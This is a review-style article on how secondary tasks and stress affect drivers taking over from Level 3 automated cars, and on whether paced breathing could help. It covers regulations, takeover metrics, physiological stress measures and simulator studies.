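# Stress from Secondary Tasks When Drivers Take Over from Automated Cars, and Whether Stress Regulation Can Offset It

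## What a takeover requires of the driver, and the case for regulating stress

In conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather, while the person in the driver's seat may read, work or watch a video. When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume manual driving, and the driver has seconds to respond. Research on this handover has grown quickly since about 2010, much of it on distraction and fatigue. Researchers have also studied, though less often, whether drivers who have just dealt with a hostile phone call or a tight deadline take over worse than calm ones, and whether a calming technique such as paced breathing (breathing slowly in time with a rhythm) would help.

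### Automation levels, and what is on sale

The car industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering society, that runs from Level 0 (manual driving) to Level 5 (a car that never needs a driver). At both Level 2 and Level 3 (conditional automation), the car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself. A Level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time, but a Level 3 driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 automation, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

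Almost no new cars are now sold with Level 3 automation. At the start of 2026 only BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered it, and BMW's €6,000 option worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h (Heise, *Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes-Benz then dropped it when it revised the S-Class. BMW doesn't offer it on the facelifted 7 Series either, citing weak demand, but is still developing it (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Other carmakers are still working towards Level 3. Volkswagen is testing it in China and wants to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*), and BYD now has a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

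UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule for such systems. Under the text carried by MarkLines, a car must switch off any built-in display the driver was using for other things as soon as it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop by itself, but except in a severe failure it must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. China's first mandatory standard, which applies from 1 July 2027, requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

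### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is answering a work email on a tablet when the car detects a broken-down lorry in its lane. She first has to notice the takeover request, which is easier when the car combines a sound with a visual signal than when it uses only one. Then she has to put the tablet down and stop thinking about her half-written sentence. She looks up at the road and, if she is careful, at the mirrors.

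She can look back at the road faster than she can understand what is happening on it. While her eyes were on the tablet, she lost what researchers call situation awareness, the knowledge of what is around the car and what is about to happen. To rebuild it, she has to recognise that the lorry is stationary, the left lane is free and a van is coming up behind. Only then can she make a sound decision about whether to brake in her lane or change lanes. After steering or braking, she has to stabilise the car by correcting her first movement until speed and lane position settle.

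These steps overlap, and people often do them out of order. A driver can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely reflexive. If so, the driver's state of mind should mainly affect the later steps.

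An interruption after the takeover request, such as a ringing phone, can also impair the takeover. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, with 45 people who watched videos of a moving car and pressed buttons to change its lane or speed. A cue announced the takeover, and in half the trials participants had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before they could respond to the road. Cues that indicated the coming manoeuvre sped up responses by 50 milliseconds without the interruption and by 37 milliseconds with it. The effect is small, and response times were measured only from when the driving task appeared, so they exclude the time spent on the word task. The experiment is still relevant to any aid that keeps demanding attention after the request.

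### Time budget, takeover time and takeover quality

The time budget is how long the car would take after the takeover request to reach the hazard, or the limit of what its system can handle, if it kept its speed and lane. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Experimenters commonly count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal travels more than 10% of its range. Some studies measure only until the hands touch the wheel, which gives shorter times; Liang and colleagues leave those out. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after taking over. Its measures include lane deviation, peak acceleration and the smallest time to collision, which is the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

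The table below shows how these quantities depend on each other at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second. Gold and colleagues (2013), as cited in the review by Liang and colleagues, tested time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at that speed and found mean takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds. The first two rows convert those means into distances, assuming the car holds its speed until the driver acts. The third row adds a hypothetical slow driver. The last column gives the constant deceleration needed to stop the car just short of the obstacle.

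| Driver | Time budget | Takeover time | Distance to obstacle at the request | Distance used before the driver acts | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, short budget | 5 s | 2.10 s | 167 m | 70 m | 97 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average, longer budget | 7 s | 2.89 s | 233 m | 96 m | 137 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| Slow, longer budget | 7 s | 5.00 s | 233 m | 167 m | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |

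Drivers with the short time budget acted 0.8 seconds sooner but still had 40 metres less road in front of them when they did. The slow driver would need to brake about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road.

A short takeover time does not prove that the takeover was good, since it may only reflect an emergency. Liang and colleagues report that when the time budget is tight, drivers tend to respond quickly but control the car poorly, because they overreact. For example, a driver can achieve a short takeover time by braking hard on reflex, without knowing that a van is close behind, or by swerving into a lane she has not checked.

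A single measure of takeover quality can also mislead. One study in the review treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. In research on stress, a stressed driver might act sooner but control the car worse, which would look like an improvement if the experiment recorded only takeover time.

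### Typical values

Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 takeover cases from earlier studies and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Conditions explain part of the variation. In a study by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Individuals differ even more. In a study by Melcher and colleagues (2015), drivers with a 10-second budget at 100 km/h took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. Distributions like this have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for slower drivers.

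Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026), in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, put the average time to regain control after a secondary task at about six seconds. That is more than twice the average from Zhang and colleagues, most likely because it was measured to a later point than the driver's first deliberate input.

Experimenters most often use a time budget of 7 seconds, although Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds still had poor situation awareness. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. The right time budget depends partly on speed; Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h and suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

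Liang and colleagues also subtract typical takeover times from the recommended budgets to see how much time a driver should have left after the first input. This averages 6.0 seconds, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study that recommended 15 seconds raises the average, but without it the remainder is still about 5.3 seconds, twice the takeover time. Most of a recommended budget is therefore for what the driver does after first touching the controls.

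The usual 7 seconds is also less than the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 provides for. Many laboratory takeovers are therefore harder than those a driver of an approved car should normally face, so a harm found in them could be smaller on the road.

### What a driving simulator can and cannot show

In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a car cabin, or at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, facing screens that show the road. The simulated car drives itself for some minutes while the participant does an assigned task. Then a takeover request sounds, with an obstacle a few seconds ahead. The computer records steering, pedal position, speed and lane position many times a second. Cameras may track the participant's eyes, and sensors may record heart rate or skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Because every participant meets the same obstacle in the same traffic, the experimenter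 can attribute a difference between groups to the one factor that varied. Road tests can't provide this control, and it would be unethical to send upset drivers towards a real obstacle.

Simulator experiments cannot establish a crash rate, because real crashes are rare, the experiments are small, and simulated collisions hurt nobody. Researchers therefore infer danger from indirect measures such as lane deviation, but simulator results don't show how many crashes a given deviation would cause. Participants also know that a takeover request is coming. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which practice changed behaviour, with drivers braking less after repeated requests in the simulator and taking over faster on real roads. An ordinary owner, by contrast, might get her first serious request in an emergency.

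In 1,143 takeovers in real cars that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers, the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds, as calculated by Liang and colleagues. That is less than half the average from the pooled literature. But the manufacturers' drivers were supervising test vehicles and had to watch the road as part of their job, so the difference doesn't by itself show that simulators overstate takeover times.

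Stress is hard to study in a simulator because the experimenter has to create it, with a task, a film or a threat of bad marks, and the takeover itself carries no physical danger. It is unclear whether the resulting stress is a milder form of what drivers feel on the road or a different kind of stress. Research on Level 3 driving is also limited. Of the 85 studies of driver state that Wu and colleagues reviewed, only 12 dealt with it directly, while 49 used tasks that approximate its demands.

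### The argument for regulating stress

The proposal to calm drivers before a takeover depends on five premises:

1. Secondary tasks can cause stress that lasts until the takeover.
2. This stress, and not only the workload of the task, impairs the takeover.
3. Paced breathing lowers such stress.
4. A car can guide the breathing at little attentional cost, meaning that the guidance takes little attention away from driving or from getting ready to drive.
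5. Lowering the stress restores the takeover.

The first premise depends partly on how long the stress lasts. An upsetting phone call matters here only if the driver is still upset when the takeover request comes, which may be twenty minutes later.

The second premise depends on the difference between mental workload and stress. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited processing capacity that a task takes up, while stress is the response to a situation that seems threatening or beyond one's ability to cope. A crossword can be demanding without being stressful. If workload alone makes takeovers worse, breathing exercises treat the wrong cause, and interrupting the task earlier would make more sense.

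The third premise depends on the kind of stress involved. Breathing exercises might help people with chronic anxiety over weeks of practice but do little for someone in a moving car who has just had an argument.

The fourth is constrained by the time budget. At six breaths a minute, a common pace for slow breathing, one breath takes ten seconds, which is longer than a 7-second budget. The guidance therefore has to take effect before the request, while the driver is busy with something else or in a pause between tasks. If it continues after the request, it competes with every step of the takeover.

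The fifth premise needs its own evidence even if the other four hold. Breathing exercises could calm a driver without improving her takeover, because she still has not looked at the road for ten minutes or because she is now a little too relaxed to act quickly. An experiment could test this directly by making drivers stressed, calming some of them with guided breathing, and comparing how well the two groups then control the car.

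## Stress, workload and arousal, and whether secondary tasks cause stress

The case for calming drivers rests on the assumption that secondary tasks cause stress that lasts until the takeover. To test this, researchers have to separate stress from a task's other effects on the driver, such as mental workload and arousal. This is hard to do with measures like heart rate, because a difficult puzzle and a hostile phone call can both raise it.

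### Four terms and four hard cases

Acute stress, the short-lived kind that matters at a takeover, involves a sense of threat or of being unable to cope, whereas mental workload depends only on how much capacity a task uses. Emotional states in general vary in arousal, which is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated, and in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels. Anger and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence.

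Some psychologists also describe positive stress, the pleasant tension people feel before a race or a performance. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2021), in *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, study only negative stress because it matters more for safety. Negative stress is activating and unpleasant, but the person must also judge that something is at stake and may go wrong.

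| Situation | Workload | Arousal | Valence | Acute stress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A difficult puzzle the driver enjoys | High | Medium | Pleasant | No, because nothing is at stake and she can stop |
| An easy phone call with bad news | Low | High | Unpleasant | Yes, if the news threatens something she cares about |
| A long, boring drive | Low | Low | Mildly unpleasant | No, though it may make her tired |
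| A report due in ten minutes | High | High | Usually unpleasant | Only if she doubts that she can finish |

Listening to a few sentences of bad news on the phone takes little capacity, so a car that estimated only workload would rate the driver as having plenty to spare. But she may keep thinking about the news after the call, which also takes up capacity. Stress can therefore create workload, which is one reason it is hard to separate the two in experiments.

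Whether an automated drive is boring depends on the level of automation. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) note in *Acclimatizing to automation* that supervising an automated car can be demanding and stressful because the driver has to stay ready to step in. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, so her boredom is closer to a passenger's.

### Weighing demands against means

The same secondary task can stress one driver and not another. Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman explained such differences in 1984 with a theory that still guides research on driver stress. In their theory, people feel stress when they judge that something they care about is at stake and that the situation demands more than they can cope with. A driver with a report due in ten minutes may panic if she has written nothing, but may only feel busy if she has written most of it.

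*Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* (Maillant, Jallais and Dabic, 2025) uses a more detailed theory of this type, by the psychologist Klaus Scherer. In this theory, a person evaluates whether an event matters to her goals, what it implies, who caused it, what she can do about it, and whether it breaks a social norm. For example, someone who overtakes a traffic jam in the emergency lane breaks a norm, and the drivers stuck in the queue can do nothing about it. Automation may change what a driver can do about an event, since she can't accelerate or change lanes in response unless she takes back control.

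If these theories are right, an experimenter can't tell from the task alone whether it was stressful, and has to check how each participant perceived it. The theories also imply that there are several ways to lower stress. One is to calm the driver's body, and another is to reduce the demands on the driver, for example by extending the deadline.

### What each measure records, and what it confuses

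Stress activates two bodily systems, as *The persistent effect of acute psychosocial stress on heart rate variability* describes. The fast system acts through the nerves and adrenal glands and raises heart rate, while the slower one raises levels of the hormone cortisol. In cars, researchers mostly measure the fast system because they can record it continuously.

Heart rate is the easiest signal to obtain, but it also rises with mental workload and physical effort. *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* found higher heart rates in manual driving, but part of the difference may have come from the work of steering. The same problem arises at a takeover, when a driver who has been sitting still starts to move. Heart rate also reacts slowly. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) found that heart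 rate rose in more drivers when traffic was heavier, but the difference appeared only about 12 seconds after the takeover request, when a 7-second time budget would already have run out.

Heart rate variability is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. According to Shaffer and Ginsberg's *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (2017), a healthy heart constantly changes its rhythm, which helps the body adjust quickly to physical and mental challenges. Researchers usually expect variability to fall under stress, but they expect the same under high workload.

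A common index of it is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. *Inter-day reliability of heart rate complexity and variability metrics* gives the formula, in which RR is the time between one beat and the next and N is the number of such intervals:

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}(RR_{n+1}-RR_n)^2}$$

Five intervals of 800, 810, 790, 830 and 820 milliseconds have successive differences of 10, −20, 40 and −10. The squares of these differences are 100, 400, 1,600 and 100, which add up to 2,200. Dividing by four gives 550, and the square root of that is about 23.5 milliseconds.

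Another common index, SDNN, is the standard deviation of all the intervals, which is 15.8 milliseconds for these five. If the same intervals came in rising order, from 790 to 830, SDNN would stay at 15.8 but RMSSD would drop to 10, because each interval would be close to the one before. RMSSD therefore reflects changes from beat to beat, while SDNN also reflects a slow drift in heart rate, so two studies that both report "heart rate variability" may have measured different things.

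Five intervals are far too few in practice. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* cites evidence that 30 seconds of recording is enough for RMSSD, but that is still more than four times the usual time budget. Researchers can therefore use RMSSD to describe a driver's state before the takeover request, but hardly during the takeover. Slow breathing also changes heart rate variability directly, so a higher value during a breathing exercise doesn't prove that the person feels calmer.

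Skin conductance has a background level that drifts over minutes and brief peaks that follow particular events. Halin (2025) uses the background level and the size and frequency of the peaks to study drivers who do mental calculations. The peaks suit takeover research well because they come quickly. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, they were highest five seconds after the takeover request. However, people sweat when excited as well as when afraid, so skin conductance indicates arousal but not valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). People also differ in how many sweat glands they have on their palms.

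Breathing rate often rises with arousal, but talking changes it too, so it is hard to tell from a driver's breathing whether a phone call is stressful. Breathing can also be hard to measure in a real car. Heikoop and colleagues had to filter the signal from their breathing belt heavily, probably because the car's vibrations disturbed it.

Questionnaires are the most direct way to learn whether an experience was unpleasant. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) has one scale for how anxious people feel at the moment and another for how anxious they generally are. People rate 20 statements from 1 to 4 on each scale, so totals range from 20 to 80. Experiments on acute stress need the first scale. Because it measures anxiety, a driver who is furious or sad may score lower than her distress would justify. She also can't fill it in during a takeover, and she may guess which answer the experimenter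 hopes for.

Workload questionnaires also pick up stress. In the NASA Task Load Index, the most common one in driving research, drivers rate their frustration as well as mental, physical and time demands, performance and effort. An annoying task can therefore raise the workload score without taking up much capacity.

### How laboratories create stress

The standard laboratory method of inducing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants prepare a speech, give it in front of evaluators and then subtract numbers aloud, so the test combines mental arithmetic with the fear of being judged. *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response* compares it with a mental arithmetic task and a test in which people hold a hand in ice-cold water while someone watches. Heart rate rose above its starting level during the Trier and cold-water tests but didn't change reliably during the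 arithmetic task. This suggests that difficulty alone is a weak stressor, although speaking and cold water affect the heart by themselves, so the differences may not reflect stress alone.

Experimenters can also threaten people with electric shocks or put them under time pressure. In a driving simulator, time pressure may consist of a deadline and a virtual passenger who urges the driver to hurry. People driving manually then go faster and brake harder, so time pressure changes the driving task as well as their state of mind. Film clips, music and written memories produce an emotion without giving participants anything to cope with, so they are more like a sad film or an upsetting message than a work task.

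A real secondary task may combine several of these elements. For example, a driver on a video call with an impatient client is being judged, has limited time and risks a loss. These conditions are hard to reproduce in a moving car, so researchers have also looked for tasks that reliably cause stress there. Mathissen, Hennes and colleagues (2021) examined three candidates in *Investigation of Three Potential Stress Inducement Tasks During On-Road Driving*.

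### Does stress show in the body when the car drives itself?

Kerautret and colleagues combined 26 papers that compared driving under high and low stress. They reported each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If heart rates in a study had a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 beats.

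Across 25 comparisons with 501 drivers, stress raised heart rate (g = 0.42). The estimate for skin conductance was larger (g = 0.96), but results varied so much between studies that its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 1.98. RMSSD barely changed across six comparisons (g = −0.06).

The estimated effect on heart rate was larger in manual driving than in automated driving. In manual driving it was 0.47 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.77), based on 22 comparisons and 457 drivers. In automated driving it was 0.09 (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.51), based on three comparisons and 44 drivers.

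Three small comparisons can't show that automation protects drivers from stress. Their interval includes both zero and 0.47, the average for manual driving. With a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, the result is compatible with a change between a fall of 3 beats and a rise of 5. A direct test of manual against automated driving gave a p-value of 0.38, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

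Even with a larger sample, the cause of any difference would remain unclear. The stressors in automated driving may have been weaker, or heart rate may be a poor sign of stress in people who are sitting still. In manual driving, heavy traffic also makes people steer and brake more, which could explain part of the higher figure. Kerautret and colleagues emphasize that they tested whether a measure responds to stress, not whether it responds only to stress. In *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving*, heart rate was higher when people drove themselves, but the peaks in an electrical signal from the skin during the stressful tasks were higher when the car drove. Which condition appears more stressful therefore depends on which signal is used.

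The meta-analysis has a more basic limit as a test of the first premise. It can't show how stressful it is to work or take calls while the car drives, because many of its stressors came from the road, such as heavy traffic, complex manoeuvres and surprising events.

Heikoop and colleagues, whose paper is among the 26, gave drivers a secondary task in real traffic. Nine employees of a car company drove a Tesla Model S with Level 2 automation on British motorways, in two drives of about 32 minutes each. They followed a lead car, with a professional safety driver beside them. In one drive, they also had to press a button whenever they passed under a bridge.

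The drivers found all this easy, rating their workload at 19 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. The bridge task made almost no difference to the rating, which averaged 19 with the task and 18 without it. Average heart rate fell from 71 beats per minute in the first drive to 66 in the second, and it fell in eight of the nine drivers. Distress went up slightly in the first drive compared with before the experiment and down slightly in the second. One driver accounts for most of the initial rise, and without that driver the average change is close to zero.

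Individual drivers' heart rates suggest that the bridge task had a small effect. Between the first and second drives, heart rate fell by 2 beats per minute among the five drivers who did the task second and by 8 among the four who did it first. This would fit if getting used to the car lowered everyone's heart rate by about 5 beats per minute and the task raised it by about 3. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance, and Heikoop and colleagues considered the sample too small for significance tests.

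The study is therefore good evidence that a supervised motorway drive with an easy task need not be stressful for trained drivers. It offers little evidence about ordinary owners and none about the effect of a hostile phone call. The drivers also had to watch the road throughout, as Level 2 requires. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road comparison using four production models, also found no difference in arousal between partially automated and manual driving.

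### Do secondary tasks themselves cause stress?

For Level 3, the experiment by Du and colleagues is more informative. In a simulator, 102 university students each went through eight takeovers, each after about 90 seconds of a memory task on a tablet. They decided whether each picture matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. The harder version lowered heart rate variability, measured as SDNN, and kept the students' eyes off the road for longer. Task difficulty explained only about 1% of the variance in heart rate variability, compared with 16% of the variance in time spent looking at the road.

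Workload explains these results well enough. The students didn't rate how stressed the memory task made them, and the two versions differed in how much they had to remember. The stakes were the same in both, with 20 dollars promised for the ten best performers.

After the takeover request, the difficulty of the task no longer had a detectable effect on skin conductance or on the change in heart rate. But skin conductance peaks were larger with a time budget of 4 seconds than with 7, a difference that appeared after 5 seconds and was gone by 10. Du and colleagues interpret the larger peaks as greater stress because they were correlated with more negative facial expressions. The correlation was weak (−0.16) and explains less than 3% of the variation. An urgent request could still plausibly be stressful in itself. If so, a high reading during a takeover doesn't show that the driver was stressed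 before it.

Leaving a task unfinished may also add to arousal. In a simulator study by Wintersberger and colleagues (2018), cited by Du and colleagues, skin conductance responses were larger when the takeover request interrupted a task than when it came between two tasks. Results for tasks in general are mixed. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that measures of drivers' internal state varied with the secondary task, but without a uniform pattern.

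The evidence supports only a limited version of the first premise. Hard tasks raise workload, and sometimes arousal, but these experiments don't show that they cause distress. Social judgement and threat do cause distress in the laboratory, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't in a car. A tense call with a manager would then be stressful because of what it is about and who is listening, rather than because it is a secondary task.

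### How long stress lasts

For the takeover, the stress also has to outlast the task. How long it lasts depends on which sign of it one looks at.

Heart rate recovers quickly after mental stress. In *Decreased reaction time variability is associated with greater cardiovascular responses*, a study of 262 adults, a stressful mental task raised heart rate from 67 to 76 beats per minute, and 20 minutes later it was 66. Heart rate variability fell from 24 to 18 milliseconds and had also recovered by then. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, rose from 127 to 159 and was still 138 after 75 minutes.

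Skin conductance may take longer than heart rate to return to normal. In *Testing PET-[11C]ABP688 as a tool to quantify glutamate release in vivo*, the background level of skin conductance was still raised 20 minutes after researchers began giving people electric shocks, but was normal after an hour. This is a rough guide at best, because only eight people took part and shocks are more stressful than most phone calls.

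Cortisol is still rising when heart rate has begun to fall. *Predicting acute stress recovery*, a study of 248 adults, found that cortisol in those who responded peaked about 10 minutes after the Trier test ended and was back to its starting level 80 minutes after the test. *Estradiol Fluctuation, Sensitivity to Stress, and Depressive Symptoms in the Menopause Transition* reports that the peak usually comes 20 to 30 minutes after the start of a stressor. A driver who gets a takeover request 15 minutes after an upsetting call could therefore have a normal heart rate but near-peak cortisol.

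Reported stress doesn't follow any one of these curves. In *A large-scale perspective on stress-induced alterations in resting-state networks*, heart rate and average stress ratings both returned to their initial levels during a rest period, but 23 of the 57 participants still reported elevated stress. An average can obscure a large minority who don't recover, and a calming system would be meant for drivers like them.

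Something similar happened in a real car. Balters, Gowda and colleagues (2021), in *Individualized stress detection using an unmodified car steering wheel*, exposed commuters to a stressful or a calming situation and then had them drive around a closed circuit for about 12 minutes. After the stressful situation, the drivers still felt more stressed and tense during the drive, although their heart rate had gone down. Signs of muscle tension in their steering differed between the conditions only during the first eight turns, or just under two minutes. The analysis excluded two of the 24 participants, who had reported no increase in stress, so the result describes people who were susceptible to the stressor. The participants were also driving manually, which gave them something else to think about.

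### Anger that builds up during an automated drive

Maillant and colleagues studied emotion during an automated drive in a simulator, using data from 47 employees of Valeo, a car parts supplier. Participants first wrote for ten minutes about either an event that had made them angry or their daily routine. They then took a ten-minute, mostly automated drive with either four irritating events on the road or neutral versions of them. This gave four groups of 10 to 13 people. The researchers used writing about the past as a proxy for rumination, and during the automated drive participants had to keep thinking about what they had felt.

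Right after writing, people who had recalled an angry event felt angrier and more aroused than the group that had only neutral experiences. After a neutral drive, their anger no longer differed significantly from that group's, but their arousal was still higher. This does not show that their anger had gone, because it was still almost 20 points above its starting level on a 100-point scale, and a difference of that size can easily miss significance with so few people per group. The instruction to keep thinking about the emotion may also have prolonged it.

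Irritating traffic alone raised anger by a similar amount, which wasn't significant either. Only the people who had both recalled an angry event and met irritating traffic were clearly angrier than the neutral group at the end. Their anger rose by almost 30 points. The groups were too small to show whether the effects of the two sources add up or whether people who are already angry react more strongly to traffic.

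Sensors would have detected little of this. Heart rate didn't differ between the groups in the last minute of the drive, and no bodily measure correlated significantly with what people said they felt. SDNN was higher in people with both sources of anger than in those who had recalled anger but had a neutral drive, although variability is usually expected to fall under stress. RMSSD didn't change. A slow drift in heart rate could produce this combination, as in the five reordered intervals above. Maillant and colleagues instead suggest that anger must reach a certain intensity before it shows, or that people were trying to control it.

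Anger is only one form of distress, and none of the participants was doing a work task or taking a call. But the experiment shows why a driver's state at the takeover can't be traced to the secondary task alone. She may still be aroused from an argument after her anger has passed, and a car that cuts in ahead of her minutes before the takeover request can revive that anger.

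## What demanding secondary tasks do to a takeover without emotional stress

A work call can make a takeover worse even if the driver stays calm. When the takeover request sounds, she may be looking at a tablet or working out a price in her head, and she may still be thinking about the client while she steers. An experiment that compares drivers on a hostile call with drivers who have nothing to do measures these effects together with any effect of stress. We therefore need to know what a demanding but unemotional task does before we can judge what stress adds.

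### How a task can interfere

In a meta-analysis by Zhang (2024), tasks that involved the eyes, the hands and thinking delayed takeovers more than tasks that involved only the eyes and thinking. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite this finding in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*.

A task can also load working memory, which holds and processes information for a few seconds at a time. A driver who is doing sums with her eyes on the road may see a broken-down lorry at once but take longer to decide what to do. The load does not necessarily delay her in putting her hands on the wheel. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, cite an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues (2016) in which drivers who had been emailing, reading news or watching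 a video put their hands on the wheel about as quickly as drivers without a task.

Finally, a task can linger in the mind and leave less capacity for the road in the first seconds of manual driving.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory, which predicts which tasks will interfere most with each other. According to the theory, people have several partly separate pools of attention, and two tasks interfere to the extent that they need the same pool. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, and so do handling words and handling spatial layouts. Reading email therefore conflicts directly with watching the road, while listening to a podcast conflicts much less. Following spoken directions leaves the eyes free but may still interfere with judging a gap in traffic, because both are spatial.

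In 2017, Engström and colleagues proposed the cognitive control hypothesis to explain which parts of manual driving suffer under mental load. They argue that load impairs only actions that need deliberate control, because they are unpractised or the situation is uncertain, and spares actions that have become automatic. Braking for a car that is rapidly growing larger in view, for example, is automatic. Insects, birds and mammals all have nerve pathways that detect looming objects, so the response needs little thought. Drivers rarely practise changing to a particular lane on command, so the hypothesis predicts that load will impair it.

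Together, the two theories predict that a hands-free call does little harm when the driver only has to brake behind a slowing car. The call should do more harm when she has to choose between braking and changing lanes, and a task that also takes her eyes off the road should do the most harm.

### Tasks that take the eyes off the road

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared everyday tasks in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*. In a simulator, 18 drivers each went through six takeovers, three on a highway and three on city streets. Before each takeover, they listened to music, watched an entertaining video, or read news and summarised it aloud. The researchers timed each driver's first effective response by hand from video recordings.

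Drivers took longest to take over after summarising news on the highway and after watching the video in the city. The abstract's statement that they took longest after summarising news therefore holds only for the highway. The paper reports the differences as Cohen's dz, the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Multiplying dz by the square root of the number of drivers gives the t-statistic of a simple paired test.

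| Comparison of reaction times | Size of dz | Drivers | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| City slower than highway | 0.68 | 12 | 2.37 |
| News slower than music | 0.50 | 12 | 1.74 |
| Video slower than music | 0.33 | 12 | 1.14 |
| News slower than video | 0.09 | 13 | 0.32 |

With 12 drivers, t must exceed 2.20 for a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the difference between city and highway meets that threshold. The results are compatible with a delay from video and news, but the experiment is too small to establish one. It also had no condition without a task, so music served as the baseline. The 17 drivers interviewed generally found summarising news the most distracting.

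Du and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 102 students, but compared only the easier and harder versions of the tablet task. Both versions used the same pictures and buttons so that only memory load would differ, but the students still looked at the road less during the harder one. People who find a task hard keep looking at it, so memory load and eye movements are hard to separate even in an experiment designed to do so.

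Watching the road less had no clear effect on the takeover. Du and colleagues published the driving results separately, and as Goodridge and colleagues summarise them, neither the harder task nor a warning of 4 instead of 7 seconds changed takeover times. The shorter warning led only to higher peak acceleration. But every student had to stop a tablet task and look up before every takeover, so the experiment can't show how much faster they would have been with no task.

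Goodridge and colleagues also object to the statistics in the paper on bodily responses. Its tests have more than 500 degrees of freedom, as if over 500 people had taken part, although many of the 683 usable takeovers came from the same students. This can make small differences look more certain than they are. The same caution applies to the tests by Wang and colleagues, which have 806 degrees of freedom for 42 drivers.

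### Tasks that leave the eyes free

Wang and colleagues tested whether the kind of thinking matters. Their 42 drivers, none of whom had used advanced driver assistance before, each went through 21 takeovers in a Level 3 simulator with a warning of 10 seconds. They had to leave the motorway by an exit, change lanes to avoid an accident, or slow down for fog. Before the takeover they had either no task or one of three kinds of mental task, all of which they answered aloud:

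- In the memory task, they repeated the latest item in a sequence, the one before it, or the one before that. Psychologists call these versions 0-back, 1-back and 2-back.
- In the calculation task, they counted backwards from 3,000 in steps of 3 or 5.
- In the spatial task, they listened to a description of a route and worked out which way the traveller was facing at the end.

Drivers rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 21, and the higher the rating, the longer they took to switch off the automation. Takeover time rose by 0.07 seconds more per point with the calculation task than with the memory task (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). This is a difference between two slopes, so it grows with workload. A ten-point rise would lengthen takeover time by 0.7 seconds more with calculation than with memory. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues instead treat the 0.07 seconds as a fixed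 delay, which would hardly matter.

Higher workload was also associated with lower speed after the takeover, by 0.21 metres per second for each additional point of workload. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers who felt overloaded drove more cautiously. The lower speed is weak evidence of poor control, since two of the three situations required drivers to slow down.

The same team, Wang, Wang and colleagues, analysed takeover quality further in a second paper, *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*. They evidently used the same experiment, since the sample, tasks and ethics approval number match. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates a network of associations at once. Drivers whose workload was one standard deviation higher took about 0.2 standard deviations longer to take over. Workload had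 no significant link with takeover quality, which they derived from braking, acceleration and the largest deviation from the lane centre.

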